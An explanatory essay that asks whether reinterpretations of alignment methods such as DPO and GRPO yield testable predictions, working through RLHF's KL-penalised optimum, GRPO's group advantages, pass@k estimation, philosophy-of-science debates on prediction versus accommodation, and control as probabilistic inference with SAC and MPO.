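# Do unifying reinterpretations of alignment methods produce testable predictions?

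## Preference training, rewards and divergences: the background

Alignment training adjusts a language model that already writes fluent text so that it gives answers people prefer or answers a checker marks correct. There are many methods for doing this, and papers regularly prove that one method is really another. DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) trains a model directly on human comparisons of answers. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) has the model write several answers to one question and scores each against the others. Claims of hidden equivalence appear in the titles of *Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2025) and *It Takes Two: Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025).

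Results like these are reinterpretations, which show that a method can also be described as a different method or a different problem. Some reinterpretations give engineers something new to build, or lead to a prediction that a measurement could prove wrong. Others are only relabellings, which change the vocabulary but nothing that anyone could build or observe. Telling the two apart takes some mathematics, most of which comes from a single optimisation problem and its solution.

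### The policy, the reference model and RLHF

A language model is a probability distribution over text. The usual kind learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it (Korbak, 2024, *Aligning language models with human preferences*). Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of a whole response. In reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards, the system being trained is called the *policy*, written π. Here the policy is the language model, treated as a distribution over responses, and π(y|x) is the probability of response y to prompt x. When the prompt is fixed, π(y|x) is shortened to π(y).

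The reference model, π_ref, is a copy of the model from before preference or reward training. It has usually already been fine-tuned on example answers, because a model without this fine-tuning tends to continue a question instead of answering it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of such a model following a question about the capital of France with questions about Germany and Italy.

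Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from the reference model, π_ref, and has two stages. In the first, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and engineers fit a reward model to their choices. In the second, the engineers train the policy to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting from π_ref. (Lambert, and Rafailov and colleagues, count three stages because they include the earlier fine-tuning.) The second stage is *online*, meaning it trains on responses from the current policy. DPO in its original form is *offline*, meaning it learns from a fixed dataset of comparisons.

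RLHF is now one part of a longer process, which Lambert describes as also including fine-tuning on examples and RL on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Tülu 3, a fully open recipe from 2024, used about a million example answers and a million preference pairs, then a small final round of RL on roughly 10,000 checkable prompts. That final round has since become far larger, and GRPO became well known through its use there.

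### From comparisons to rewards

Human choices are comparisons, and the second stage of RLHF needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model. It assigns each answer a score, or reward, r, and sets the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 at

P(1 beats 2) = σ(r1 − r2), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 0.5 probability of being preferred. With a lead of 1, the higher-reward answer has a probability of about 0.73, and with a lead of 2, about 0.88. Only the difference in rewards matters, so adding 100 to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues prove that it also leaves the best policy under the RLHF objective unchanged, and their method depends on this invariance.

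An explicit reward model is typically a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for the whole response. Training minimises the average of

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

over the recorded comparisons. If the chosen answer leads by 2, the loss is about 0.13; if it trails by 2, the loss is about 2.13. This is the ordinary loss for a two-way classifier, with "which answer did the person pick?" as the thing to classify.

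Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, that people's preferences are sometimes circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce this, because A would have to score higher than itself. Annotators also disagree with one another, and a single score per answer averages out their disagreement. Any reinterpretation whose proof relies on Bradley–Terry has both problems.

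### KL divergence and its relatives

The penalty for drift needs a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), summed over all responses y.

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree everywhere and positive otherwise. Unlike a distance, it can change when the distributions are swapped. Suppose the reference model gives three possible answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a policy always gives the third. Then KL(π‖π_ref) is log 10, about 2.3, but KL(π_ref‖π) is infinite, because the policy gives zero probability to answers that the reference model does produce. RLHF uses the first order, which penalises a policy heavily for favouring answers that are very unlikely under the reference model, but fairly lightly for dropping answers that are likely under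 it.

The KL divergence belongs to a larger family. Take any convex function f with f(1) = 0 and define

D_f(π‖π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y) f(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

This is the f-divergence for that f. It applies f to the ratio of the two probabilities for each answer and averages the results under the reference model. Because f is convex, the average is never negative. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives KL(π‖π_ref), f(u) = −log u gives KL(π_ref‖π), and f(u) = |u − 1|/2 gives the total variation distance, which is half the summed absolute difference between the two sets of probabilities. Some choices of f push a policy to concentrate on a few good answers, and others push it to keep covering everything the reference model might write.

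### The penalised objective and its optimum

The second stage of RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

E[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where E[r] is the average reward of the policy's responses and β is a positive number that sets the price of drift. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it saw in training, so a policy that wanders off can collect high scores for bad answers. And without the penalty, the best policy is the one that gives the single top-scoring answer every time.

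The optimum has an exact formula, which takes only a few lines to derive. Since the KL divergence is itself an average under π, the objective is one average:

E[r − β log(π/π_ref)] = −β E[log(π / (π_ref exp(r/β)))].

The quantity π_ref exp(r/β) in the denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to 1. Call its sum over all responses Z, and divide by it:

π* = π_ref exp(r/β) / Z.

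Substituting π* back in turns the objective into

β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not involve π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the optimum, and the value it achieves is β log Z. Rafailov and colleagues give the full derivation in an appendix and credit the formula to earlier work.

Suppose the same three answers, with reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, have rewards 0, 1 and 2, and that β = 1.

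| Answer | π_ref | Reward | π_ref × exp(r) | π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.34 |

The third column of numbers sums to Z ≈ 2.15. Answer C has the highest reward but is only the second most likely, because B started out three times as likely as C and, at β = 1, an extra point of reward multiplies an answer's relative odds by only e, about 2.72. The average reward rises from 0.5 to 1.06, and subtracting the KL divergence of about 0.30 leaves a net value of 0.77, which equals log Z. A policy that always answered C would have a reward of 2 and a KL penalty of 2.30, for a net value of −0.30, compared with 0.5 for the untrained reference model. At β = 0.1, answer C takes more than 99.9% of the probability. At β = 10, the three probabilities are 0.57, 0.31 and 0.12, close to those of the reference model.

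Many reinterpretations in this literature rearrange that formula for π*, so its limits matter. The proof allows π to be any distribution, but a real network has finite capacity and training and may end up far from π*. The formula multiplies the reference probabilities, so a response with π_ref = 0 stays at zero however high its reward. Z is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute for a language model. DPO avoids Z by solving the formula for r, which lets us calculate an *implicit reward*, β log(π/π_ref), from a trained policy without a separate reward model.

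### Policy gradients and GRPO

Since calculating π* directly is infeasible, the RL stage works towards it by trial and error. In a policy-gradient method, the policy generates several answers to a prompt, and a reward model or checker scores them. An optimiser then adjusts the network's parameters to make answers with positive scores more probable and answers with negative scores less probable, in proportion to the size of the score. The cycle then repeats with new answers.

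Raw rewards make this very noisy. If every answer scores between 8 and 10, training raises the probability of every sampled answer, even the mediocre ones, and the difference between 8 and 10 has a visible effect only over many samples. The remedy is to subtract a baseline, roughly the expected reward for that prompt. The result is the *advantage*, which measures how much better the answer did than usual. Lambert notes that a baseline that does not depend on the particular answer reduces the noise without changing the average direction of the update.

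Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind much of the early work on RLHF, learns its baseline with a second network, typically about as large as the policy. That costs a lot of memory. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, replaced the network with simple arithmetic. For each question the policy writes a group of answers, 64 in that paper's experiments, and answer i receives the advantage

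A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If one answer out of four is correct, with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The rest of the algorithm follows PPO closely, including a clipping rule that limits the gain in the objective from moving a token's probability far in one batch.

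Two consequences of the formula come up repeatedly in arguments about what GRPO is. The first is that if every answer in a group is right, or every answer is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. Wu and colleagues base their comparison with DPO partly on this fact. The second is that an answer's advantage depends on the other answers in its group. In an example from *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025), two answers with rewards 1.0 and 0.6, alone in a group, get advantages of +1 and −1. If two worse answers are added, with rewards 0.3 and −0.2, the original pair gets about +1.3 and +0.4. The gap between them shrinks from 2 to about 0.9, and the update now makes the weaker answer more likely instead of less. In DPO the comparison between two answers does not depend on which others are present, so the paper concludes that GRPO and DPO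 are not equivalent. This seems to conflict with *Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO*, but the two papers use different standards of sameness. Wu and colleagues mean that the methods share a form of update, which raises better answers relative to worse ones, while the other paper requires the methods to treat every pair the same way.

*DeepSeekMath* kept the KL penalty but added it to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. Lambert reports that many later systems for RL on checkable answers switch the penalty off. With β = 0 there is no π* of the form derived above, so a reinterpretation that starts from that formula does not automatically cover these systems.

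### Pass rate and pass@k

When a checker marks each answer right or wrong, the reward is 1 or 0 and its average has a plain meaning. The *pass rate* is the probability that one sampled answer is correct. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, so the pass rate is pass@1. For a single problem with pass rate p and independent samples,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

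A problem that the model solves one time in ten has a pass@10 of about 0.65.

Researchers have to estimate these numbers from a finite set of answers, and the obvious way of doing it is slightly wrong. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that putting the measured pass rate into the formula gives answers that are too low on average. Its remedy is to draw n answers, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and work out the chance that k answers picked from the n without replacement include a correct one:

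1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one correct answer out of four and k = 2, this gives 0.50, against 0.44 from the naive formula. *PythonSaga* (2024), a paper on testing code-writing models, notes that n varies a great deal between published evaluations, from 20 to 200 within one model comparison.

Benchmarks average pass@k over many problems, so two models with the same average pass rate can have different pass@k scores. For example, one model might solve every problem half the time, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass rate of 0.5, but pass@10 is 0.999 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

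## When an equivalence says something about the world

A short argument seems to show that no reinterpretation could ever predict anything:

1. A reinterpretation is a theorem. Given certain definitions and assumptions, method A is also method B.
2. A theorem is true whatever anyone measures.
3. A statement that is true whatever anyone measures predicts nothing.
4. So a reinterpretation predicts nothing.

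The argument holds for the theorem itself, since no experiment on a language model could refute the formula for π*. But researchers usually want such a theorem to apply to real training runs. That requires a further claim, often unstated, that real networks and data come close enough to meeting the theorem's assumptions, and this claim can be false.

The most direct way to get a prediction is therefore to check the assumptions. Take the formula for π* and compare two answers to the same prompt. Z cancels, leaving

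log(π*(y1)/π_ref(y1)) − log(π*(y2)/π_ref(y2)) = (r1 − r2)/β.

For answers C and A in the earlier example, both sides equal 2. After a real RLHF run, an engineer can compute the left side from the trained policy and the reference model, and the right side from the reward model. If training reached the optimum, plotting the left side against the right with β left out gives a straight line of slope 1/β. Scattered points would show that the network did not reach π*, though the algebra would still hold. Similarly, RLHF provably shares an optimum with fitting the policy to the comparisons by maximum likelihood, but RLHF often does better in practice, so at least one of the proof's assumptions must be failing.

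An equivalence can also bring in tools from another field. The loss for a reward model is the loss for a two-way classifier, so the usual checks on classifiers apply to it. Among pairs where the model gives one answer a 0.73 chance of winning, people should choose that answer about 73% of the time, which can be tested on new comparisons.

Sometimes a proof reveals a choice that nobody had noticed making. Logistic regression and the support vector machine, which look like separate inventions, can be written as one fitting problem with log loss in the first and hinge loss in the second, which makes the loss a setting to vary. Similarly, once the KL penalty in RLHF is written as one f-divergence among many, engineers can swap in another and measure what changes.

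Finally, an equivalence theorem can yield a prediction when combined with a claim about how networks learn. Suppose two methods share an optimum, and suppose networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones. Together, though not separately, these assumptions suggest that the method with the simpler function to learn will do better on small datasets, and that the gap will close as the data grow. If the gap doesn't close, the claim about learning is the first assumption to doubt.

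### The same optimum, the same gradient or the same model

How much room an equivalence leaves for a prediction depends on which property the two methods share. They have the *same optimum* if the same policy is the best possible under both. They have the *same expected gradient* if, for any setting of the network's parameters, they push the parameters in the same direction by the same amount on average. They produce the *same trained model* if they finish with the same network when given the same starting network, data and random numbers.

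Sharing an optimum is the weakest of these and guarantees little, as a small example shows. Suppose π* gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. One team uses RLHF, which amounts to minimising KL(π‖π*), as the rearranged objective showed. Another team draws a huge number of answers from π* and trains a policy to imitate them by maximum likelihood, which amounts to minimising KL(π*‖π). Both divergences are zero only when π equals π*, so the two methods have the same optimum. Now suppose both teams must use a small network that cannot distinguish B from C and so gives them equal probability.

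| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared optimum, π* | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| RLHF with the small network | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Imitation with the small network | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The imitation team's model gives the bad answer C a quarter of the time, more than twice as often as the RLHF team's. The two teams use opposite orders of the KL divergence, so RLHF makes B much less likely in order to keep C rare, while imitation produces more C because it has to cover B. Real networks do not have this particular defect, but they have other limits that nobody can list in full.

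A proof that two methods have equal expected gradients would rule this example out, but the trained models could still differ. Suppose a policy has a single parameter θ and picks the better of two answers with probability σ(θ), starting at θ = 0. The better answer has a reward of 10 and the worse one 8. With raw rewards and a step size of 1, a policy-gradient update moves θ by +5 if the policy samples the better answer and by −4 if it samples the worse one, an average of +0.5. With a baseline of 9 subtracted from the rewards, the update is +0.5 for either answer. After one step, the policy with the baseline picks the better answer 62% of the time. The policy without it picks the better answer 99% of the time if it sampled that answer first, and 2% of the time if it sampled the worse one. In the second case, it will almost certainly sample the worse answer again and, because 8 is a positive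 reward, make that answer even more likely. A much smaller step size would mostly prevent this, but a proof about expected gradients does not cover step sizes.

The strongest equivalences leave no difference to observe. Suppose a checker scores wrong answers −1 instead of 0. GRPO's rescaling within each group cancels the change, so the advantages are unchanged, and two runs with the same random seed give the same model apart from rounding. Weaker equivalences leave more for an experiment to detect, but a proof of equivalence alone does not show which method will perform better.

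### Predicting a result and fitting one

Most reinterpretations recover the formula of an existing method that already works. Philosophers call this *accommodation*, as opposed to prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the debate over whether prediction deserves more credit to the nineteenth century.

Imre Lakatos, writing around 1970, judged whole research programmes instead of single theories. A programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters keep and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they adjust when the data disagree. Lakatos called a programme theoretically progressive if each new version predicts some unexpected fact, and empirically progressive to the extent that those predictions come true. The claim that alignment training is really probabilistic inference looks like a hard core. No single experiment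 could overturn it, but we can still ask whether the people working on it keep finding things nobody expected.

Philosophers of science have disagreed about which facts count as unexpected. Karl Popper and Lakatos required that nobody know the fact when the theory appeared, so the strength of the evidence depends on when the fact was discovered. John Worrall and Elie Zahar asked instead whether the theorist had used the fact to build the theory. Astronomers knew about the oddity in Mercury's orbit before general relativity, but Einstein did not use it to build the theory, so it counts by their standard.

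Worrall's usual example is the wave theory of light, which does not specify the wavelength of sodium light. An experimenter shines sodium light through two slits, measures the bright and dark fringes and calculates the wavelength from them. The completed theory fits the fringes, but this supports it only for someone who already has other reasons to think light is a wave. If the same wavelength also gives the right pattern for a single slit, the wave theory itself gains support. A researcher who chooses β to make the formula for π* match one training run is like the experimenter with two slits. Checking whether the formula matches another run, with β fixed in advance, would test it.

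Overfitting is what makes accommodation suspicious, according to Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*. A theorist who already has all the data can keep adding adjustable parts until the theory fits the noise as well. One guard against this is the Akaike criterion, which scores a model by

log(probability of the data under the model's best fit) − k,

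where k is the number of adjustable parameters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells their story of Penny Predictor, who builds a theory on part of the data and predicts the rest, and Annie Accommodator, who builds hers on everything. For an onlooker who can compare the two theories' scores directly, it makes no difference who predicted what. For one who cannot, Penny's success can be evidence that her theory is not overfitted.

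Reinterpretations also have adjustable parts: the divergence, the reference distribution, and the rule for turning a score into a reward. A framework that allows any convex function f is very flexible, so its ability to fit several existing methods is weak evidence that it explains why they work.

Some philosophers deny that prediction has any special merit. John Maynard Keynes called this merit "altogether imaginary" and thought that theories proposed before the data usually have other support, which is the real reason to believe them. Colin Howson gives the counterexample of someone who draws many tickets from an urn of black and white ones, finds that a certain fraction are black, and proposes that roughly the same fraction of the whole urn is black. The hypothesis comes from the data, and the data still support it very well. But Howson's example works because everyone already accepts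 the model of the draws and only one number is left to estimate, whereas in a unifying account of alignment methods the model itself is in doubt.

Prediction also has a drawback. According to the Encyclopedia's summary, Dellsén (2025) argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* that data a theorist predicted are more likely to have been manipulated than data the theorist accommodated. This should especially worry machine-learning researchers, because the person who announces a prediction often also chooses the benchmark and when to stop running experiments.

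### What unification is worth

Reinterpretations also appeal because they bring many methods under one description. The philosopher Philip Kitcher held that to explain is to derive many phenomena by the same pattern of argument, so that there are fewer facts to accept as basic. The derivation of π* does well by that standard. Whether unification also makes a theory more likely to be true is a separate question, which Myrvold (2016) answers using an example with coins in *On The Evidential Import of Unification*.

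Two reports each list ten flips, and both read HHHTTHTHHT. They may describe the same ten flips of one fair coin, or flips of two different fair coins. Either way, each report taken alone had a probability of 1 in 1,024. But if there was only one coin, a reader could predict the second report exactly from the first, so the match favours the one-coin hypothesis over the two-coin hypothesis by a factor of 1,024. Myrvold shows that, on a logarithmic scale, the support for a hypothesis is the sum of what each piece of evidence contributes separately, plus a term for how much more informative the hypothesis makes the pieces about each other. A third hypothesis, that there were two coins and the flips happened to match, gets the same support from the match. It gains nothing overall, because its starting probability was 1,024 times lower than that of the plain two-coin hypothesis.

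Myrvold's *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification* uses the choice between Ptolemy and Copernicus as its historical case. In Ptolemy's system, a planet's period and the timing of its apparent backward motion can be set independently. In Copernicus's system, the planets' periods, including the Earth's, determine that timing.

An equivalence between two alignment methods is testable if we can learn about one method by measuring the other. If GRPO behaves like DPO, then a failure engineers have seen in DPO should also appear in GRPO under matching conditions, and researchers can check whether it does. If the equivalence gives no reason to expect that, the two methods share only notation.

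The same mathematics can describe systems that work in different ways. Colombo and Hartmann's *Bayesian Cognitive Science, Unification, and Explanation* gives the example of a formula for combining sources of information, which weights each source by its reliability, the inverse of its variance. The formula fits people who judge an object's height by sight and touch together, and researchers have used it with some success for groups of three to ten people jointly judging a noisy display. This doesn't imply that a group works like the brain's sensory system. Colombo and Hartmann still find this kind of unification useful, because if one model predicts behaviour across many tasks, its features are a reasonable guess at what to look for in the mechanism.

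The physicist Richard Feynman went further in the 1965 Nobel lecture and defended reformulations that add no prediction at all. Theories that agree on every observation can still lead their users to different next steps, because "different views suggest different kinds of modifications which might be made". Feynman had found a new but equivalent way to write quantum mechanics. When Hans Bethe said in a lecture that the theory of the electron needed some modification, even a physically wrong one, to make an infinite quantity finite, Feynman could propose one straight away. The new formulation only required replacing one sharply peaked function with a slightly wider one, and the proposal worked. Feynman also admitted that most of the ideas developed along the way never reached the final theory, and that the reformulation had not been strictly necessary.

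### The "just-so story" complaint

Cognitive scientists have had a version of this argument about Bayesian models, which describe perception, memory and reasoning as the near-optimal combination of prior beliefs with new evidence. In 2011, Jones and Love complained that many of these models were based on an analysis of the environment and the task, with little attention to what happens inside the head. Chater and colleagues replied that the extreme position Jones and Love attacked was "purely a construct" of their imagination.

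Bowers and Davis then made a broader attack in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*. A Bayesian model needs a prior, a likelihood (how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis) and a utility function, and its builder can adjust all of them after seeing the data. They argue that if people had behaved differently, a different Bayesian model would have shown that behaviour to be near-optimal. One of their examples is a model of motion perception. Its builders added a function converting actual contrast into perceived contrast, to bring the model closer to human performance, and kept their main claim that motion perception is near-optimal.

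In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) replied that the critics had confused models with frameworks. A model makes specific assumptions about a specific phenomenon, and an experiment can refute it. A framework is a set of tools for making models. No experiment refutes it directly, but it can be unproductive if its models need constant patching and rarely make new predictions that hold up. They point out that if frameworks had to be directly refutable, the germ theory of disease would count as unfalsifiable too. They add that rival models have just as many adjustable parts, only less visible ones. Their best example is a 2006 study of everyday predictions, in which Griffiths and Tenenbaum measured how the quantities were distributed in the world and used those measurements as the priors, which removed the freedom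 that Bowers and Davis object to.

Bowers and Davis (2012) agree in their rejoinder, *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, that productivity is the right test. But they think the Bayesian framework does badly on it, because its models rarely make a novel prediction that existing non-Bayesian models miss. The same test suits unifying frameworks in alignment, where the divergence and the reward are adjustable in the way the prior is in Bayesian models.

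### A better method and a confirmed idea

If a reinterpretation leads to a new method that beats a baseline, the win is only weak confirmation of the reinterpretation. According to the philosopher Deborah Mayo, a hypothesis passes a severe test only if it would probably have failed had it been false. Comparison with a baseline is often not a severe test, because new methods often win for reasons unrelated to the theory behind them, such as more tuning, a different learning rate or longer answers. If, say, 95% of published methods with a correct rationale beat their baselines, and 90% of those with a mistaken one do too, a win multiplies the odds in favour of the rationale by only about 1.06.

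Lipton and Steinhardt complained about this in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018). They cited work on language modelling in which a decades-old network design, once properly tuned, outperformed newer designs whose inventors had credited their gains to the architecture.

The usual remedy is an *ablation*, which removes one component and keeps everything else the same, including the effort spent on tuning. Suppose a reinterpretation calls for an extra term in the DPO loss, and adding it raises a benchmark score by three points. If the gain remains when researchers delete the term, the term was not responsible. If the gain disappears, the term matters, but the theory behind it may still be wrong, since any term that kept the updates small might have worked as well. Researchers should therefore also try a term of similar size that the theory gives no reason to use. A stronger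 test is possible if the theory implies that the term helps only under certain conditions, such as when the policy has drifted far from the reference model. An equally large gain without any drift would then count against the theory, even if the method is useful.

### Four outcomes

A reinterpretation may be only a *relabelling*, a change of vocabulary. It has led to a *new method* if someone used it to design a new training procedure or a new, working change to an existing one. A method that beats a baseline is useful, but that result does not show why the method works.

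The other two outcomes require a novel prediction, meaning an observable consequence that could have turned out false and that the reinterpretation's proponents did not use to construct it. The outcome is *prediction supported* if a measurement agrees with the prediction and *prediction refuted* if it does not. A refutation means that an assumption or an added claim about learning is wrong, since a measurement cannot disprove the theorem itself.

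One reinterpretation can have several of these outcomes. It might lead to a widely used method and also to a false prediction about that method. Relabelling is the only outcome that excludes the others, and the judgment that a reinterpretation only relabels is always provisional. For example, Feynman had not used the new formulation to solve any relativistic problems until Bethe's lecture.

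## Control as probabilistic inference

Planning means working out which actions will lead to a good result. Control as inference turns this into a problem of inference, or working out what probably happened given some evidence. It treats success as the evidence by assuming that the task went well and then calculating which actions the agent probably took.

Control engineers have long known that controlling a linear system to minimize a quadratic objective leads to the same equations as estimating its state from noisy measurements. From about 2005, several researchers extended this connection beyond linear systems. Hilbert Kappen developed KL control, Emanuel Todorov described a general duality between control and estimation, Marc Toussaint planned robot movements by approximate inference, and Brian Ziebart arrived at maximum-entropy RL while trying to recover people's goals from their behaviour.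 In the tutorial that became the standard account, *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) pointed out that the derivations differ but share the same basic framework and objective.

### The optimality variable

An agent in state s takes action a, collects a reward r(s,a) and moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′|s,a). These transition probabilities are the *dynamics*, and a *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and actions over an episode. Levine adds a yes-or-no variable O to every step, with

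p(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s,a)).

Although O = 1 is called "optimal", O is random, and a higher reward only makes O = 1 more likely. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, rewards must be zero or negative. Subtracting the largest possible reward from every reward ensures this.

Before seeing any evidence, the model treats all actions as equally likely. Now condition on O = 1 at every step. By Bayes' rule,

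p(trajectory | every O = 1) ∝ p(trajectory under the dynamics) × exp(total reward).

If the dynamics are deterministic, each extra point of reward makes a possible trajectory e times as probable. This is the same formula as for π*, with a uniformly random reference policy and β = 1.

An agent needs action probabilities, and it can get them by working backwards from the last step. Let Q(s,a) be the log probability that O = 1 from now to the end, given the current state and action, and let V(s) be the same quantity given only the state. Leaving out constants, the deterministic case gives

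Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s,a)), summed over actions

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)).

These are the *soft Bellman equations*. The ordinary Bellman equation, which much of RL is based on, uses the largest Q-value, while the soft version uses the log of the sum of the exponentiated Q-values. For a single choice between rewards of 2 and 1, the ordinary value is 2, and the best policy always takes the better action. The soft value is log(e² + e), about 2.31, and the corresponding policy takes the better action 73% of the time.

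The average reward of that policy is 1.73. The other 0.58 is its *entropy*, −Σ π log π, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. In general, the policy from this calculation maximises expected reward plus entropy, so researchers call the approach maximum-entropy RL. Replacing exp(r) with exp(r/β) gives the entropy a weight of β, and as β shrinks to zero the problem becomes ordinary RL.

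### What goes wrong when the world is random

With random dynamics, the same calculation gives

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log E[exp(V(s′))],

where E averages over the possible next states. Suppose one action leads to a fair coin toss worth +3 or −3, and another leads to a sure 1. The toss is worth nothing on average, but its value in this formula is log((e³ + e⁻³)/2), about 2.31. The resulting policy takes the gamble 79% of the time.

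The error comes from conditioning on success, which changes the coin's probabilities as well as the actions' probabilities. Given success, the coin landed on +3 with probability 99.8%. Similarly, every lottery winner bought a ticket, but that is not a reason to buy one. Levine describes the mistake as assuming that the agent has some control over the dynamics.

The repair uses *variational inference*, which replaces an awkward distribution with the closest member of a more convenient family. Here the family contains every trajectory distribution that has the true dynamics and some policy π. Minimising the KL divergence from such a distribution to the conditioned one amounts to maximising

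E[total reward − Σ log π(a|s)],

because the dynamics appear in both distributions and cancel. This is expected reward plus entropy once more, now for a random world. The corrected equation is

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s′)].

The toss is now worth 0, and the policy takes the sure 1 with probability 0.73.

Fixing the dynamics is a standard kind of approximation, but probability theory does not require it. Levine introduced it because acting on the exact posterior can end in disaster. The corrected framework therefore accommodates the right attitude to risk but does not predict it. When a language model writes an answer, each token is just added to the text, so the dynamics are deterministic and the problem does not arise.

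### Soft Q-learning, Soft Actor-Critic and MPO

The framework led to new algorithms. Soft Q-learning, from 2017, trains a neural network to satisfy the soft Bellman equations. Its successor, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), uses one network, the actor, to represent the policy and others, the critics, to estimate Q. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) lists SAC's ingredients as separate actor and critic networks, the reuse of old data and the entropy term.

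*Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (2018) introduced MPO, which starts from the same optimality variable and alternates two steps. It reweights the current policy's actions in proportion to exp(Q/β), then trains the network to imitate the reweighted actions by maximum likelihood. The reweighted policy has the same form as π*, with the current policy as the reference.

*Co-Adaptation of Algorithmic and Implementational Innovations in Inference-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Furuta, Kozuno and colleagues, 2021) derives SAC and MPO from one objective. SAC keeps its reference policy uniform and so optimizes a compromise between reward and entropy, while MPO keeps updating its reference policy and, in the ideal case, reaches the optimum for reward alone. The two also fit their networks using the KL divergence with its arguments in opposite orders.

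The framework also helps identify design choices. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) points out that two popular planning methods, the cross-entropy method and path-integral control, differ only in the probability they give to O = 1. Path-integral control makes it proportional to exp(total reward), while the cross-entropy method makes it 1 above a reward threshold and 0 below. Millidge and colleagues also sort algorithms by whether they produce single actions or whole plans, and whether they optimise afresh in each state or learn one function for all states. They find no classic algorithm that learns a function from states to whole plans, and suggest building one, but do not test the idea.

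### How much of the success comes from the inference view

SAC did very well on simulated robots, and *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) took its results as a sign that maximum-entropy methods can beat conventional ones on hard tasks. Furuta and colleagues checked this by swapping implementation details between algorithms while leaving the underlying mathematics alone. These are some of their average scores on three simulated bodies:

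| Algorithm | Ant | Humanoid | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 5,532 | 8,081 | 15,254 |
| SAC with a single Q estimate | 1,163 | 768 | 15,701 |
| SAC with layer normalisation added | 7,349 | 8,146 | 13,074 |
| MPO | 6,584 | 5,709 | 11,769 |
| MPO without layer normalisation | 2,135 | 5,039 | 6,064 |

SAC normally trains two estimates of Q and uses the lower one, to avoid overestimating the value of actions. Without the second estimate, it loses nine-tenths of its score on Humanoid, although it still does well on HalfCheetah, where a fall does not end the episode. This technique comes from TD3, an algorithm that was not developed from the inference view. MPO outscores SAC on Ant, but not once SAC uses layer normalisation, a generic way of rescaling the signals inside a network. A ranking of these algorithms is therefore weak evidence about the theory behind them.

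One detail does connect to the theory. SAC uses a function to squash its actions into the permitted range. When Furuta and colleagues removed the function, training broke down on most tasks, probably because the entropy term rewards ever wider action distributions. MPO and a related method gained little from the squashing and often did worse with it.

*Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) reports a more direct test. The derivation uses entropy in two places. The policy update favours spread-out choices now, and the critic adds the entropy of future choices to the value of each state. Yu and colleagues kept the entropy in the policy update but removed it from the critic, and performance and robustness stayed the same or improved. The modified algorithm no longer follows from the soft Bellman equations, so SAC's success doesn't come from adhering closely to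 them.

*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows why the critic's entropy can do harm, using a small example where actions are numbers from −1 to 1. Negative numbers lead to a good state and the rest to a bad one. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 give a reward of 1 and all others give −20. In the bad state, every action gives −1. With an entropy weight of 1, the bad state has a higher soft value (about −0.3) than the good state (about −0.6), because in the bad state the agent can act randomly without lowering its reward. SAC learned to enter the bad state, but PPO did not.

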